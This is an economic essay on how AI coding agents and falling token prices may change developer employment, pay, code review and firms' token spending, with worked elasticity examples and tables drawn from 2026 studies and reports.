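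Dario Amodei took a hopeful view in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans agrees that the remaining tasks can become more valuable, but warns that wages are harder to predict once full automation becomes a credible alternative. The gains may also go to only some workers. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that firms can keep a top job while eliminating the role of the less expert workers who used to do the automated task. Software firms could keep the senior developers who make decisions and check the work, but stop hiring the junior developers who wrote the code.

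The 2.4-fold gain depends on a generous assumption about how much extra time improves quality. If each extra hour helps less than the one before, so that quality rises only with the square root of the hours spent, automating the coding raises output about 1.5-fold. Workers may also not spend all the freed time on other tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes people turning some of it into leisure at work by finishing the same tasks with less effort.

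Because qualities multiply, automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating another. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may therefore adopt automation for several tasks at once, even when the technology improves smoothly. The same happens in the four-task example when the price of automation falls smoothly. Suppose each unit of output is worth $10 and automating a task costs $250 a day. Without automation, the developer produces $160 of value. After paying for automation, the firm would have $129 left if it automated one task and $140 if it automated two, so it does neither. If the price falls to $230, automating one task still leaves less than $160, but automating two leaves $180. The firm goes straight from automating no tasks to automating two when the price falls below $240.

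This supports the people who expect rapid change, because small effects so far don't rule out a sudden reorganisation later. The chaining model in the previous section leads to the same conclusion. But an agent's work on a feature often costs a few dollars, far below the threshold in the example. If firms are still waiting to automate specification and checking, that is probably because agents don't do them well enough, and cheaper tokens would help only as far as they improve the results.

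### Does accountability require people to read the code?

A firm that sells faulty software has to answer to its customers, and sometimes to a court. It can't pass that responsibility on to a model, which has no money to pay damages and no business to lose. But a firm can be responsible for code that none of its staff has read, just as a shop can be responsible for goods that it didn't make. How much checking people do is a choice, and a firm that only wants to minimise its costs will have someone check a change when

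cost of checking < chance that the check prevents a serious fault × cost of the fault

The 20-minute check from the earlier example costs about $21.70. If it prevents a serious fault in one change out of 100, it is worth doing when such a fault would cost more than $2,170. If agents improve until the check prevents a serious fault in only one change out of 10,000, the fault would have to cost more than $217,000. People would then keep checking changes to a bank's payment system, but might stop checking changes to an internal sales dashboard.

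Some defenders of human judgement accept exceptions. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that people need to understand a program to take ownership of it, and that they can't hand that understanding over to AI. But he lists three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: proofs of concept, software for personal use and cyberattacks. Mistakes in a prototype or a personal tool usually do little harm, and the harm from a cyberattack falls on someone else.

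Ordinary firms can face a milder version of the attacker's incentive. A company that skips human review can release features sooner and charge less for them. If its customers can't tell the difference, or if they bear most of the losses when something goes wrong, its competitors will be pressed to skip review too. Competition favours careful firms only where failures are easy to see and customers can leave.

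The review bottleneck at Anthropic supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because people still read code at one of the firms that rely most on agents. But the bottleneck also gives Anthropic a strong reason to find a substitute for human reviewers, since faster review would now speed up everything else.

### Will people go on deciding what to build?

Willison finds AI useful for deciding and verifying as well as for execution. But he thinks the value of a developer's work still depends on how deeply the developer understands the problems and the agents' solutions.

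An AI agent with access to a company's code and records could answer some of Mastykarz's questions about the button, such as which service owns a function, whether an interface already exists and what the security rules are. If nobody wrote down why an earlier team decided against the button, the agent would have to ask someone who remembers. Mastykarz also asks which business constraints the company is optimising for. If managers disagree about that, searching can't settle the question, and someone with authority has to choose. With better models and records, AI could therefore do much of the specification work and still leave the final choices to people. Making those choices might occupy far fewer people than specification does now.

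A more radical possibility is that many programs won't need specifying, because nobody will write them. *The End of Software Engineering* (2026) argues that agents will deliver results directly instead of building software to produce them. A manager who wants last month's invoices matched to payments could ask an agent to do it, and no developer would have to design a program for the job. Nearly free inference makes this more plausible, because the main economic reason to write a program for a repeated job is that running it costs less than having an agent redo the work each time. But the manager still has to say what counts as a match and notice when the agent gets one wrong, and the agent may not apply the same rule every month, as a conventional program would.

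Kapoor and Narayanan have since joined Rishi Bommasani in announcing a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks to AI's effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Deciding what software to build is also open-ended, so this is some evidence that it will be harder to automate than coding, though they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

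They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. But they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and call identifying a bottleneck only the "starting point" of analysis. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether computer simulation or different regulation, for instance, could make testing faster.

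A software firm could similarly record the reasons for its decisions where agents can find them, release changes to a few users at a time so that mistakes do less damage, and reserve human review for code where a fault would be serious. This is consistent with the June essay, which claimed only that better models alone wouldn't remove the bottlenecks. But it brings Narayanan and Kapoor closer to the people who expect rapid restructuring, and their main remaining disagreement is about how long firms will take to reorganise.

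## The case that cheaper software means more work for developers

The number of developers depends on how much software people want as well as how much human work each piece of software needs. Many in the industry expect cheap code to raise demand so much that developers end up with more to do. They usually call this the Jevons effect, after an observation about coal that the economist William Stanley Jevons published in 1865.

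### From coal to code

As steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal than ever, because steam power became cheaper and people found new uses for it. Willison (2024) applied this idea to programming early on, suggesting that if code cost less to write, demand for custom software might grow enormously, and employers would find it easier to justify hiring engineers because each could deliver more.

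The analogy leaves out a step. What grew in Jevons's account was the use of coal, and the matching claim about AI is that people will use more tokens. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made that claim in 2025 when he wrote that "we will see its use skyrocket". People may well commission more software too. But a developer is less like the coal than like the stoker who shovelled it, and more steam engines meant more stokers only if each engine still needed about as many. At Louisiana State University's business school, Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, go so far as to suggest that the industry's use of the term could be a sleight of hand, an indirect way to signal that AI might displace a great deal of human labour. (This is Rajesh Narayanan, not the Princeton computer scientist.)

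According to Imas, higher productivity creates jobs when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by more than 1%. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If buyers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and buyers want twenty times as many, it needs twenty. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds a second requirement, that the technology can't easily replace the workers. The theory of derived demand combines both requirements.

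### When cheaper tokens lead to more hiring

Firms hire developers because customers want software, so economists call the demand for developers a derived demand. Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out what such demand depends on, and the textbook chapter *Labor Demand Elasticities* explains their results by splitting the effect of a price change in two. When one input gets cheaper, firms use more of it and less of the others for each unit they produce, which is the substitution effect. Their product also gets cheaper and they sell more of it, so they need more of every input, which is the scale effect.

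Suppose firms make software from tokens and developers' time, and tokens account for a share s of the cost. A 1% fall in the token price then lowers the cost of software by s%. If the price elasticity of demand for software is η, customers buy s × η% more of it. The substitution effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. When tokens become 1% cheaper, firms raise the ratio of tokens to developers' time by σ%. To keep output the same while doing so, they cut developers' time by s × σ%. Putting the two effects together,

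percentage rise in demand for developers = s × (η − σ), for each 1% fall in the token price

Angrist's MIT lecture notes, *Labor Demand* (2024), give the same formula for labour and capital. Cheaper tokens raise the demand for developers only if customers respond to cheaper software (η) more strongly than firms respond to cheaper tokens (σ).

This threshold differs from Imas's because labour is the calculator factory's only cost, so the price of its calculators can fall only as fast as its workers speed up. Software can get cheaper because the tokens used to make it get cheaper, even if developers work no faster. Hiring can therefore grow with η below 1 if tokens are hard to substitute for developers, and may not grow even with η well above 1 if they are easy to substitute.

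The formula assumes that wages stay fixed, that competition makes firms pass the savings on to customers, that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that firms can buy as many tokens as they like at the going price.

### A 90% price cut, worked through

For a large price cut, the formula above is too rough, because the token share changes along the way. An exact version needs an assumption about how firms combine the two inputs. The usual choice is a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that σ stays the same at every price. Let p be the new token price as a fraction of the old one, and set the original cost of a unit of software at 1. Then

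new cost c = [s × p^(1 − σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ))

software bought = c^(−η)

developers' time per unit of software = c^σ

developers employed = c^(σ − η)

The last line is the product of the two before it. As an illustration, suppose tokens make up 20% of the cost, their price falls by 90%, and η is 1.5. None of these numbers is a measurement.

If σ is 0.25, the bracket is 0.2 × 0.1^0.75 + 0.8, or 0.836, and raising it to the power 1/0.75 gives a cost of 0.787. Customers buy 0.787^(−1.5) = 1.432 times as much software. Each unit takes 0.787^0.25 = 0.942 times as much developer time. Employment is therefore 1.432 × 0.942 = 1.35 times its old level.

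If σ is 2, the bracket is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 = 2.8, and the cost is 1/2.8 = 0.357. Customers buy 4.69 times as much software, but each unit takes 0.128 times as much developer time, so employment falls to 0.60 of its old level.

| After a 90% fall in token prices | σ = 0.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit of software | down 21% | down 64% |
| Software bought | 1.4 times | 4.7 times |
| Tokens used | 2.4 times | 60 times |
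| Developers employed | up 35% | down 40% |

Both columns show a Jevons effect for software, and it is much stronger in the column where developers lose their jobs. Firms in that column use 25 times as many tokens as firms in the other and employ fewer than half as many developers. So a boom in software or token use is poor evidence that developers' jobs are safe.

The two cases also diverge as the price of tokens approaches zero. With σ at 0.25, free tokens would raise employment by 45%, and most of that gain would come from the first 90% of the price cut. With σ at 2, a 99% price cut would reduce employment by 78%, and further cuts would push it towards zero.

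The low value is close to what Demirer and colleagues estimated for software in a study discussed in a later section. But σ can change, and Narayanan and Pace assume that it rises as AI models improve. In their model, customers choose between goods made by people and goods made by AI. AI can't take the whole market while σ is below 1, however low its price falls, unless the price reaches zero. Once σ is above 1, falling prices lead to AI taking the whole market. With their rough starting values, σ would pass 1 in about 20 years. That estimate leaves out better hardware and heavy investment in AI, and they stress that the pace will differ between uses.

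Cheaper tokens and better models can therefore affect developers in opposite ways. If today's models only got cheaper, σ might stay low and hiring might grow. If each price cut comes with a model that can do more of the job alone, σ also rises and may overtake η. Rules can hold σ down, as in the textbook's example of a law requiring a lifeguard at every public swimming pool. A requirement that a person approve changes to a bank's payment system would work the same way.

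### Evidence that people want more software

The optimists' best evidence is the history of the occupation. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that real software output per American developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025. Employment grew anyway, reaching a record early in 2026, because total output rose faster, by about 9.3% a year. Automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software all saved labour over that time. Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% gain from AI should turn out differently.

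The earlier gain took 22 years. If AI delivers its 50% gain within a year or two, firms could shed developers well before new demand arrives. Customers respond more to a price change in the long run because they need time to find new uses for a product.

Farming is the usual example of the opposite outcome. Machinery let far fewer people grow far more food, but people can only eat so much, so most farm jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the American economy now has more than half as many people in data science as in farming, fishing and forestry.

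Rutt, who has spent a career building software companies, argues in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers in the Age of AI Coding* that demand for software has no such limit. Rutt points out that software creates demand for more software. A firm that builds a customer database soon wants reports, backups and a version for phones. Much of the economy also has hardly any software made for it. Rutt describes a manufacturer with 50 employees that runs its factory floor on spreadsheets and plans production on a whiteboard. If development became ten times cheaper, the manufacturer could afford a program that collects data from its machines, tracks waste by shift and writes the documents its certifications require.

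Plenty of such projects surely exist, but total spending rises only if enough of them are close to being worth their current cost. Suppose 100 projects are worth doing when each costs $100,000. If halving the cost makes 300 worthwhile, total spending rises from $10 million to $15 million, and the elasticity is about 1.6. If it makes only 150 worthwhile, there was still unmet demand, but spending falls to $7.5 million, and the elasticity is about 0.6.

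Rutt also concedes that the manufacturer may be held back by having nobody who can say what the program should do, oversee the work or cope when it breaks, rather than by the cost of code. He calls this "the weakest link in the argument". He still thinks cost matters most, because a firm that saves enough on development can hire a part-time technician, but says he is less certain than he would like to be. He suggests watching whether construction, agriculture and local government start to hire developers.

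Bessen warns that even strong demand can be satisfied, as happened in textiles. Machines removed most of the labour from making cloth during the nineteenth century, but cloth became so cheap, and people bought so much more of it, that employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, so further price cuts attracted few extra sales and jobs disappeared. A roughly straight demand curve would produce this pattern, because demand along a straight line is elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones. Nearly free software would be at the low end, so two decades of growth at much higher prices are a poor guide to how demand would respond.

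Fortune (2026) adds two occupations missing from the optimists' history. Cash machines didn't increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs even while the accounting industry as a whole grew.

Some forecasts of growing demand also come from companies that need that growth. GitLab, which sells tools to software teams, made one in May 2026. Willison (2026) advised taking it with "a big grain of salt" because GitLab's business depends on having more developers to sell to, and its share price had halved in a year.

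### Programming deflation

The programmer Kent Beck calls the steady fall in the cost of writing software "programming deflation". In ordinary deflation, prices across the economy keep falling, so people put off buying things because they expect them to be cheaper later. That weakens demand, which lowers prices further. Beck asks whether the same could happen with software, with managers delaying programs because they will cost less to write in the future.

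How tempting this is depends on what the delay costs. Leaving interest aside, it pays to build now rather than in a year's time if

benefit from having the program for a year > cost today × fraction by which the cost will fall

If a program costs $50,000 now and will cost half as much next year, waiting saves $25,000, so a firm should wait unless the program would earn at least that much in the meantime. A $500 program whose price will also halve has to earn only $250 to be worth building now. Firms therefore have less reason to wait as software gets cheaper, provided the benefits don't shrink as well. This fits Beck's view that people will experiment straight away once trying something costs next to nothing. Firms also have less reason to wait when most of the cost is human work, since that part won't be cheaper next year. They have the most reason to wait on big projects whose main cost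 is tokens, so some of the demand that optimists expect could be delayed.

Beck also thinks programming deflation is healthier than ordinary deflation, because it comes from better tools rather than weak demand, and some of the cheap software will be tools that make programming even cheaper. But he calls it pointless to predict whether substitution or the Jevons effect will be stronger, and advises developers to learn skills that will be scarce either way, such as knowing what is worth building and making many cheap programs work together.

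His comparison with publishing is less comforting than he suggests. Publishing was expensive in 1995, and when it became free, people wrote far more, but much of the new writing was unpaid.

### Who would do the extra work?

In *Jevons Inversion*, David Jayatillake argues that the same could happen to programming. He expects demand for software engineering to explode, but not demand for software engineers "as we've known them". The usual argument assumes that the same people will keep doing the work. Coding agents let anyone who is good with spreadsheets describe a program, test it and ask for changes until it works. A person who needs to reformat some data once can have an agent write a throwaway script in seven minutes, instead of spending two hours doing it by hand or waiting weeks for the engineering department.

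Such programs can also do without much of the work developers now do. Commercial software has to serve thousands of users, keep their data separate, and come with documentation and support. A program that one person runs on their own laptop needs little of this. Jayatillake thinks engineers who write similar business applications at one company after another will lose the most, and those who build databases, compilers and security systems will keep their jobs, though there are fewer of them.

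His evidence for the second group's safety is dated. Over Christmas 2025, he had an agent translate a database program into another language, and most of the tests failed. Agents can now work for days on engineering tasks, so the boundary he drew between the groups has probably moved.

In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) expects the largest new wave of software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who have never hired a developer and never will. Their programs wouldn't add work for developers or take any away, because no developer would have been paid to write them. Schmidt also argues that companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers, which would limit how much extra software they commission.

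Developers do lose work when a customer builds software it would otherwise have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares the costs of buying and building to set out when a customer should build. The cost of buying is the subscription, plus the cost of installing and administering the product and of being tied to its vendor. The cost of building is that of writing, checking, hosting and maintaining a replacement, moving over to it, and bearing the losses if it fails. The replacement needs only the functions the customer uses, so a firm that crops pictures and removes backgrounds doesn't have to reproduce a professional image editor. Customers are likely to replace narrow tools first, and large, regulated or deeply connected systems last.

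There are early signs that companies are building software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey didn't establish how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked well. Meanwhile, purchased software's share of American investment rose, as did installations of the commercial products that Malo and colleagues tracked. Any shift away from vendors is not yet large enough to show in these totals.

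When customers build their own software, people can spend more total time on software even as developers lose their jobs. Suppose a vendor employs 20 developers to maintain a product for 1,000 firms. All the firms replace it with their own versions, and an office worker at each firm spends two days a month maintaining its version. That comes to 2,000 days a month, or about 95 full-time jobs, compared with the vendor's 20. None of that work goes to developers unless the firms hire some to help. In the earlier formula, office workers with agents are another substitute for developers, which raises σ.

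### When pay and employment move in opposite directions

The formula held wages fixed and treated all developers alike. David Autor and Neil Thompson, economists at MIT, drop both assumptions. In their theory, a job is a bundle of tasks that one person has to do, some of which take more expertise than others. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. Automating the hard tasks lets more people do the job, so employment grows and pay falls.

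In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) worked out which tasks 303 American occupations lost and gained between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words in its official description were. For example, computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple record-keeping, but the work inventory clerks lost included their most skilled tasks, such as computing prices.

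| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The same pattern held across the occupations as a group. The number of tasks in a job had a separate, more familiar effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew, and their pay rose.

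More software jobs would not necessarily benefit current developers. If agents let millions of less trained people do software work, employment could rise, as the optimists predict, while experienced application developers earn less. If agents take over only routine coding, employment could fall while the remaining developers earn more.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson think automating basic coding may affect senior and junior engineers differently. It should raise senior pay, because basic coding is among a senior engineer's easier tasks. For junior engineers it is the core skill, so Autor and Thompson predict lower starting pay and possibly more jobs, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. Starting pay may fall as they predict, but early hiring data go against an increase in junior jobs. In *AI-Assisted Programming and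 Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found that firms that adopted GitHub Copilot cut back their technical hiring, mostly in junior roles.

The theory makes its own assumption about demand in a footnote, which is that the elasticity of demand for what each occupation produces is greater than 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because employers needed only so much accounting. If so, the clerks are another case of demand running out. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using data on pay and employment.

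They are more confident that new kinds of work will appear. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that didn't exist in 1940, and official statistics had no category for data scientists before 2018. But the new jobs usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones.

### How strongly does demand respond to price?

Much of the optimists' case depends on η, which nobody has measured well for software. Silicon Canals points out that researchers can use supermarket scanner data to measure precisely how a 5% price cut affects sales of canned tomatoes, but have nothing comparable for software engineering. The Argument reports that Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data faster. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also treats the size of the response as an open empirical question that researchers can't answer from productivity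 gains alone.

Sales by individual firms wouldn't show how much total demand for software grows when prices fall. A company that halves its price may triple its sales by taking customers from competitors, but if every company halves its price, none gains customers this way. Demand is therefore less elastic for the whole industry than for a single firm, and the number of developers depends on the industry's elasticity.

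Bessen infers from long-run trends that demand is elastic, but a rough calculation shows that the trends could also fit inelastic demand. A 150% rise in output per developer over 22 years is about 4.2% a year. Suppose software's price fell at the same rate. If the falling price caused all of the 9.3% annual growth in output, the elasticity was 9.3/4.2, or about 2.2. But people also bought more software because they had smartphones, fast internet connections and higher incomes. If such causes account for 5 of the 9.3 percentage points, the elasticity was only about 1.0, and if they account for 7, it was about 0.55. These values give very different results in the earlier example of a 90% fall in token prices.

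| Growth in output due to other causes | Implied η | Change in employment if σ = 0.25 | Change in employment if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | up 60% | up 23% |
| 5 points a year | 1.0 | up 20% | down 64% |
| 7 points a year | 0.55 | up 7% | down 78% |

As long as tokens remain a poor substitute for developers, employment grows in every row of the table, and the doubtful evidence on demand affects only how much it grows. Once tokens become a good substitute, developers gain only if demand is about as elastic as the most generous reading of the trend suggests.

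Every row also assumes that cheaper tokens make finished software cheaper. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that gains in coding productivity don't fully carry through to software output or employment, partly because code review has become a bottleneck. Customers can't respond to a price cut that hasn't reached them, so we can't tell from the modest changes in employment so far how elastic their demand is.

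## The case that the token bill will stay large

A firm's token bill can stay large even as the price of a token approaches zero. If prices fall tenfold while its agents use ten times as many tokens, the firm pays what it paid before. People who expect the bill to stay large think use will grow at least as fast as prices fall.

In June, Gartner (2026), a firm that sells research and advice to technology managers, made the boldest forecast, that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. Its main reasons are that developers are using more tokens and that vendors are replacing flat subscriptions with charges based on use. It also assumes that light users will become regular ones, that developers will put speed and convenience ahead of cost, and that AI companies will raise prices to pay for their infrastructure. Gartner didn't give the salary or current cost it used,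 or show how it arrived at 2028.

### What firms spend per developer

When Claude Sonnet 4 was current, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, or $50 to $60 a month, with nine in ten users below $12 a day. Anthropic now puts the average among its business customers at about $13 per developer per day of use and $150 to $250 a month, with nine in ten below $30 a day of use. The monthly figure has grown faster than the daily one, which suggests developers also use the agent on more days, perhaps 15 a month instead of nine.

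A developer's tokens cost an average of $150 to $250 a month, or $1,800 to $3,000 a year. That average would have to grow 45-fold to 75-fold in two and a half years, or about fivefold a year, to pass the median American developer's pay of $135,980 by the end of 2028.

Some firms are much closer. Ramp, which handles corporate spending, tracks its customers' AI spending per employee. The Next Web reports that the median firm spent $11.38 a month, the top 10% about $611 and the top 1% about $7,500. The top 1% figure comes to about $90,000 a year, averaged over all employees and not just developers, and would need to rise by only half to pass the median developer's pay. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, estimates that Meta spends at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices. Gartner's forecast could therefore come true for the heaviest users and still be far off for a typical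 firm.

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first few months of the year. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that he was "back to the drawing board". The company had urged staff to use AI as much as possible and had ranked its engineers by how much they used. The exhausted budget shows that managers underestimated the spending, but it doesn't show that the spending was large compared with wages. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June that Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool. An engineer who reached the limit on one tool would spend $18,000 a year on tokens, about 13% of the median developer's pay.

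Metered billing has made these costs harder to overlook. Until June 2026, a GitHub Copilot customer could pay the same for a quick question as for an agent session that lasted hours. GitHub then began charging by the token at each model's published rates, though autocomplete remained available at no extra charge (GitHub, 2026). The $10 monthly plan now includes $10 of tokens, enough for three of the $3.15 jobs priced earlier. Under a flat plan, an extra token cost the customer nothing until the allowance ran out, so metering raised the price of additional use for these customers while list prices were falling.

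*How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (Pike, 2026) describes how quickly costs can build up. Pike, a programmer and start-up founder, had spent a year automating development work with his co-founder. By April, agents were handling merge conflicts, outdated dependencies and other chores with little supervision, and the co-founder shipped 30 pull requests in a day. Then Pike added up the invoices and found they were spending $10,000 a week, enough to hire "a pretty good engineer". They cut the bill sharply within a couple of days and kept most of the speed, so a large part of the spending had achieved very little.

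### What makes the bill grow

Running agents in parallel multiplies token use because each agent keeps its own copy of the instructions and the code it has read. In Claude Code, a team of agents that plan their work before starting uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. Pike's agents ran on remote machines, which made it easy to start many at once and hard to notice waste. They also uploaded unfinished work about ten times as often as agents directed by a person, and every upload set off automatic tests and checks by language models.

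Long runs add to the bill mainly through rereading. *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, by a developer who writes as baarse, describes a long Codex job that used 3.3 billion input tokens and produced 4.3 million output tokens. Almost 99% of the input was cached. At the GPT-6.2 Astra prices quoted earlier, the job would cost about $1,820, with 72% of that going to rereading cached input. Without caching, it would cost about $26,600.

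The discount on cached input also expires. By default, a customer who pays by the token has five minutes to send the next message before the entire conversation has to be processed again. With Claude Opus 5, resending a 200,000-token conversation costs 10 cents within that time and a dollar after it, so a developer who takes a longer break pays a dollar to ask even a one-line question.

Developers can also waste tokens by trying to save them. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* explains that shorter tool output may leave out something the agent needs, so the agent has to make more calls to find it. Cheap models carry a similar risk. Pike warns that a small model given too hard a task may work for a long time and submit changes that are confidently wrong.

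The choice of model makes a large difference too. In April 2026, after discounts for caching, Ramp's customers paid 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano. They paid about 20 times as much for GPT-5.5, at $1.42, and $2.31 for the ageing GPT-4o. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. The price of any given level of capability fell steeply during 2025, but customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed fairly constant. Programmers chose more capable models, on average, than any other group of users. If they keep doing so, much of the fall in price at fixed capability will not lower their bills.

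### How the layout of code affects token use

An agent also uses more tokens when the code is badly organised. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), from a series by staff at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an experiment on an application of about 150,000 lines. Agents had written the code, and hardly anyone had read it. All the code for reading and writing stored data was in one file of 17,155 lines.

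The developer refactored this file in steps, reorganising the code without changing what it does. Before the first step and after each one, a fresh agent made the same small addition to the program, and the developer recorded the result and threw the addition away. Each agent started with no memory, so it couldn't get faster with practice as a person repeating the task 15 times would, and any change in token use should come from the code.

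| | Before | After the next-to-last step | After the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total lines in this part of the program | 17,155 | 16,553 | 16,608 |
| Lines in the largest file | 17,155 | 7,225 | 3,695 |
| Input tokens for the change | 159,564 | 107,205 | 27,360 |
| Output tokens for the change | 1,705 | 2,453 | 2,113 |

Input tokens fell by 83%, although the amount of code hardly changed. The agent used fewer because it could find the few files it needed and ignore the others. Splitting the file at random places would probably have helped much less.

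The experiment has some weaknesses. The agent made the change only once at each stage, and the token counts are estimates from character counts. The estimates also seem to include each file only once, whereas a harness sends it again on every pass, so the effect on a real bill could be larger. The change was no faster afterwards, perhaps because of slow hotel Wi-Fi and an overgrown folder of temporary files.

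At $3 per million tokens, the saving is about 40 cents per change. The refactoring used at most 5 million tokens, so the savings would cover its token cost after about 38 similar changes. Cheaper tokens wouldn't alter that number, because they reduce the cost of refactoring and the savings from it by the same proportion. But the agent was poor at choosing what to refactor and needed a person to guide it. Half an hour of the median developer's time costs about $32.50, which takes 82 changes to recover if each saves 40 cents, and more than 800 if each saves 4 cents. As tokens get cheaper, firms have less financial reason to keep their code tidy for agents, and their agents may keep using more tokens than they need.

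### Does token use grow faster than prices fall?

The bill grows if the price elasticity of demand for tokens is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. This is a different quantity from the elasticity of demand for software in the previous section. For large changes, the calculation needs natural logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new use / old use) / ln(old price / new price)

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives figures for the whole market but doesn't name their source. Between October and November, paid token use rose by 79%, the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by 8%. The first two figures imply a 9% rise in spending, but the difference is probably due to rounding. The price elasticity of demand is therefore ln(1.79) / ln(1/0.61), or about 1.2.

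Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when prices fall a long way.

| Elasticity | Tokens used after a 90% price cut | Token bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | down 37% |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times | up 58% |
| 2.8 | 630 times | 63 times |

One month of data can't establish the elasticity, because the same figures could arise without any price cut. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens from a strong model at $1 per million. The next month they buy the same again, plus 79 million from a basic model at 11 cents per million. Use rises by 79%, the average price falls by 39% and spending rises by 9%, although neither model's price has changed. Something like this may have happened in November, when use of two cheap Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, increased. Demand was also already growing. Spending had risen by 40% in October,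 and new customers and new uses would have added tokens in November whatever the price.

Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, uses a longer record, 97 weeks of Ramp data ending in mid-November 2026. Over the whole period, token use grew 85-fold and spending 29-fold. Tunguz puts the elasticity at 4.3, based on an 11.1-fold rise in use and a 43% fall in price. But he also reports that spending rose 4.7-fold in the same comparison, which means the average price must have fallen by 58%. With this correction, the elasticity is about 2.8.

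A longer period smooths out monthly fluctuations, but it also leaves more time for other causes to raise demand. Coding agents spread and improved enormously over those 97 weeks. If that alone would have raised use fivefold at unchanged prices, the price cut accounts for only a 2.2-fold rise, and the elasticity drops to about 0.9. The bill would then have grown despite falling prices. Ramp's data also leave out many large contracts and purchases through cloud providers, which account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

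Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same open model, which anyone may download and run. Because the model's quality doesn't vary between providers, the effect of price should be easier to isolate. They found that when a provider's price was 1% lower, its sales were about 1.11% higher. Much of that gain comes from customers switching providers, which doesn't add to total use, so they conclude that demand across the whole market responds substantially less to price. A price cut therefore probably shrinks the total bill in the short run. Demirer and colleagues leave the long run open, since firms need time to find new uses for cheap tokens.

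A sale in the summer of 2026 also shows how much switching matters. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports what happened when two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, became about 60% and 90% cheaper on its marketplace for most of a 19-day period. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, enough to raise spending on both, while use of a third model at full price rose by only 11%. But about three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. The discounts can't explain all of the increase in use, because the two models were less than three weeks old when the sale began and their use kept growing in the six days after it ended.

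The elasticity also depends on how well tokens substitute for developers' time. In the earlier example of a 90% price cut, token use rose only 2.4-fold when tokens were a poor substitute, so the token bill fell by 76%. When they were a good substitute, use rose 60-fold and the bill grew sixfold. For the bill to be large after a steep fall in prices, then, either demand for software must be very strong or agents must take over much of what developers do. In the second case, firms would be spending money on tokens that they used to spend on wages.

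### Are current prices subsidised?

Gartner expects model prices to rise, and many developers suspect that AI companies are selling tokens below cost to win customers. There is good evidence that flat subscriptions are subsidised. GitHub said it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" of long agent sessions before it introduced metering. That doesn't show that tokens sold at list price are subsidised.

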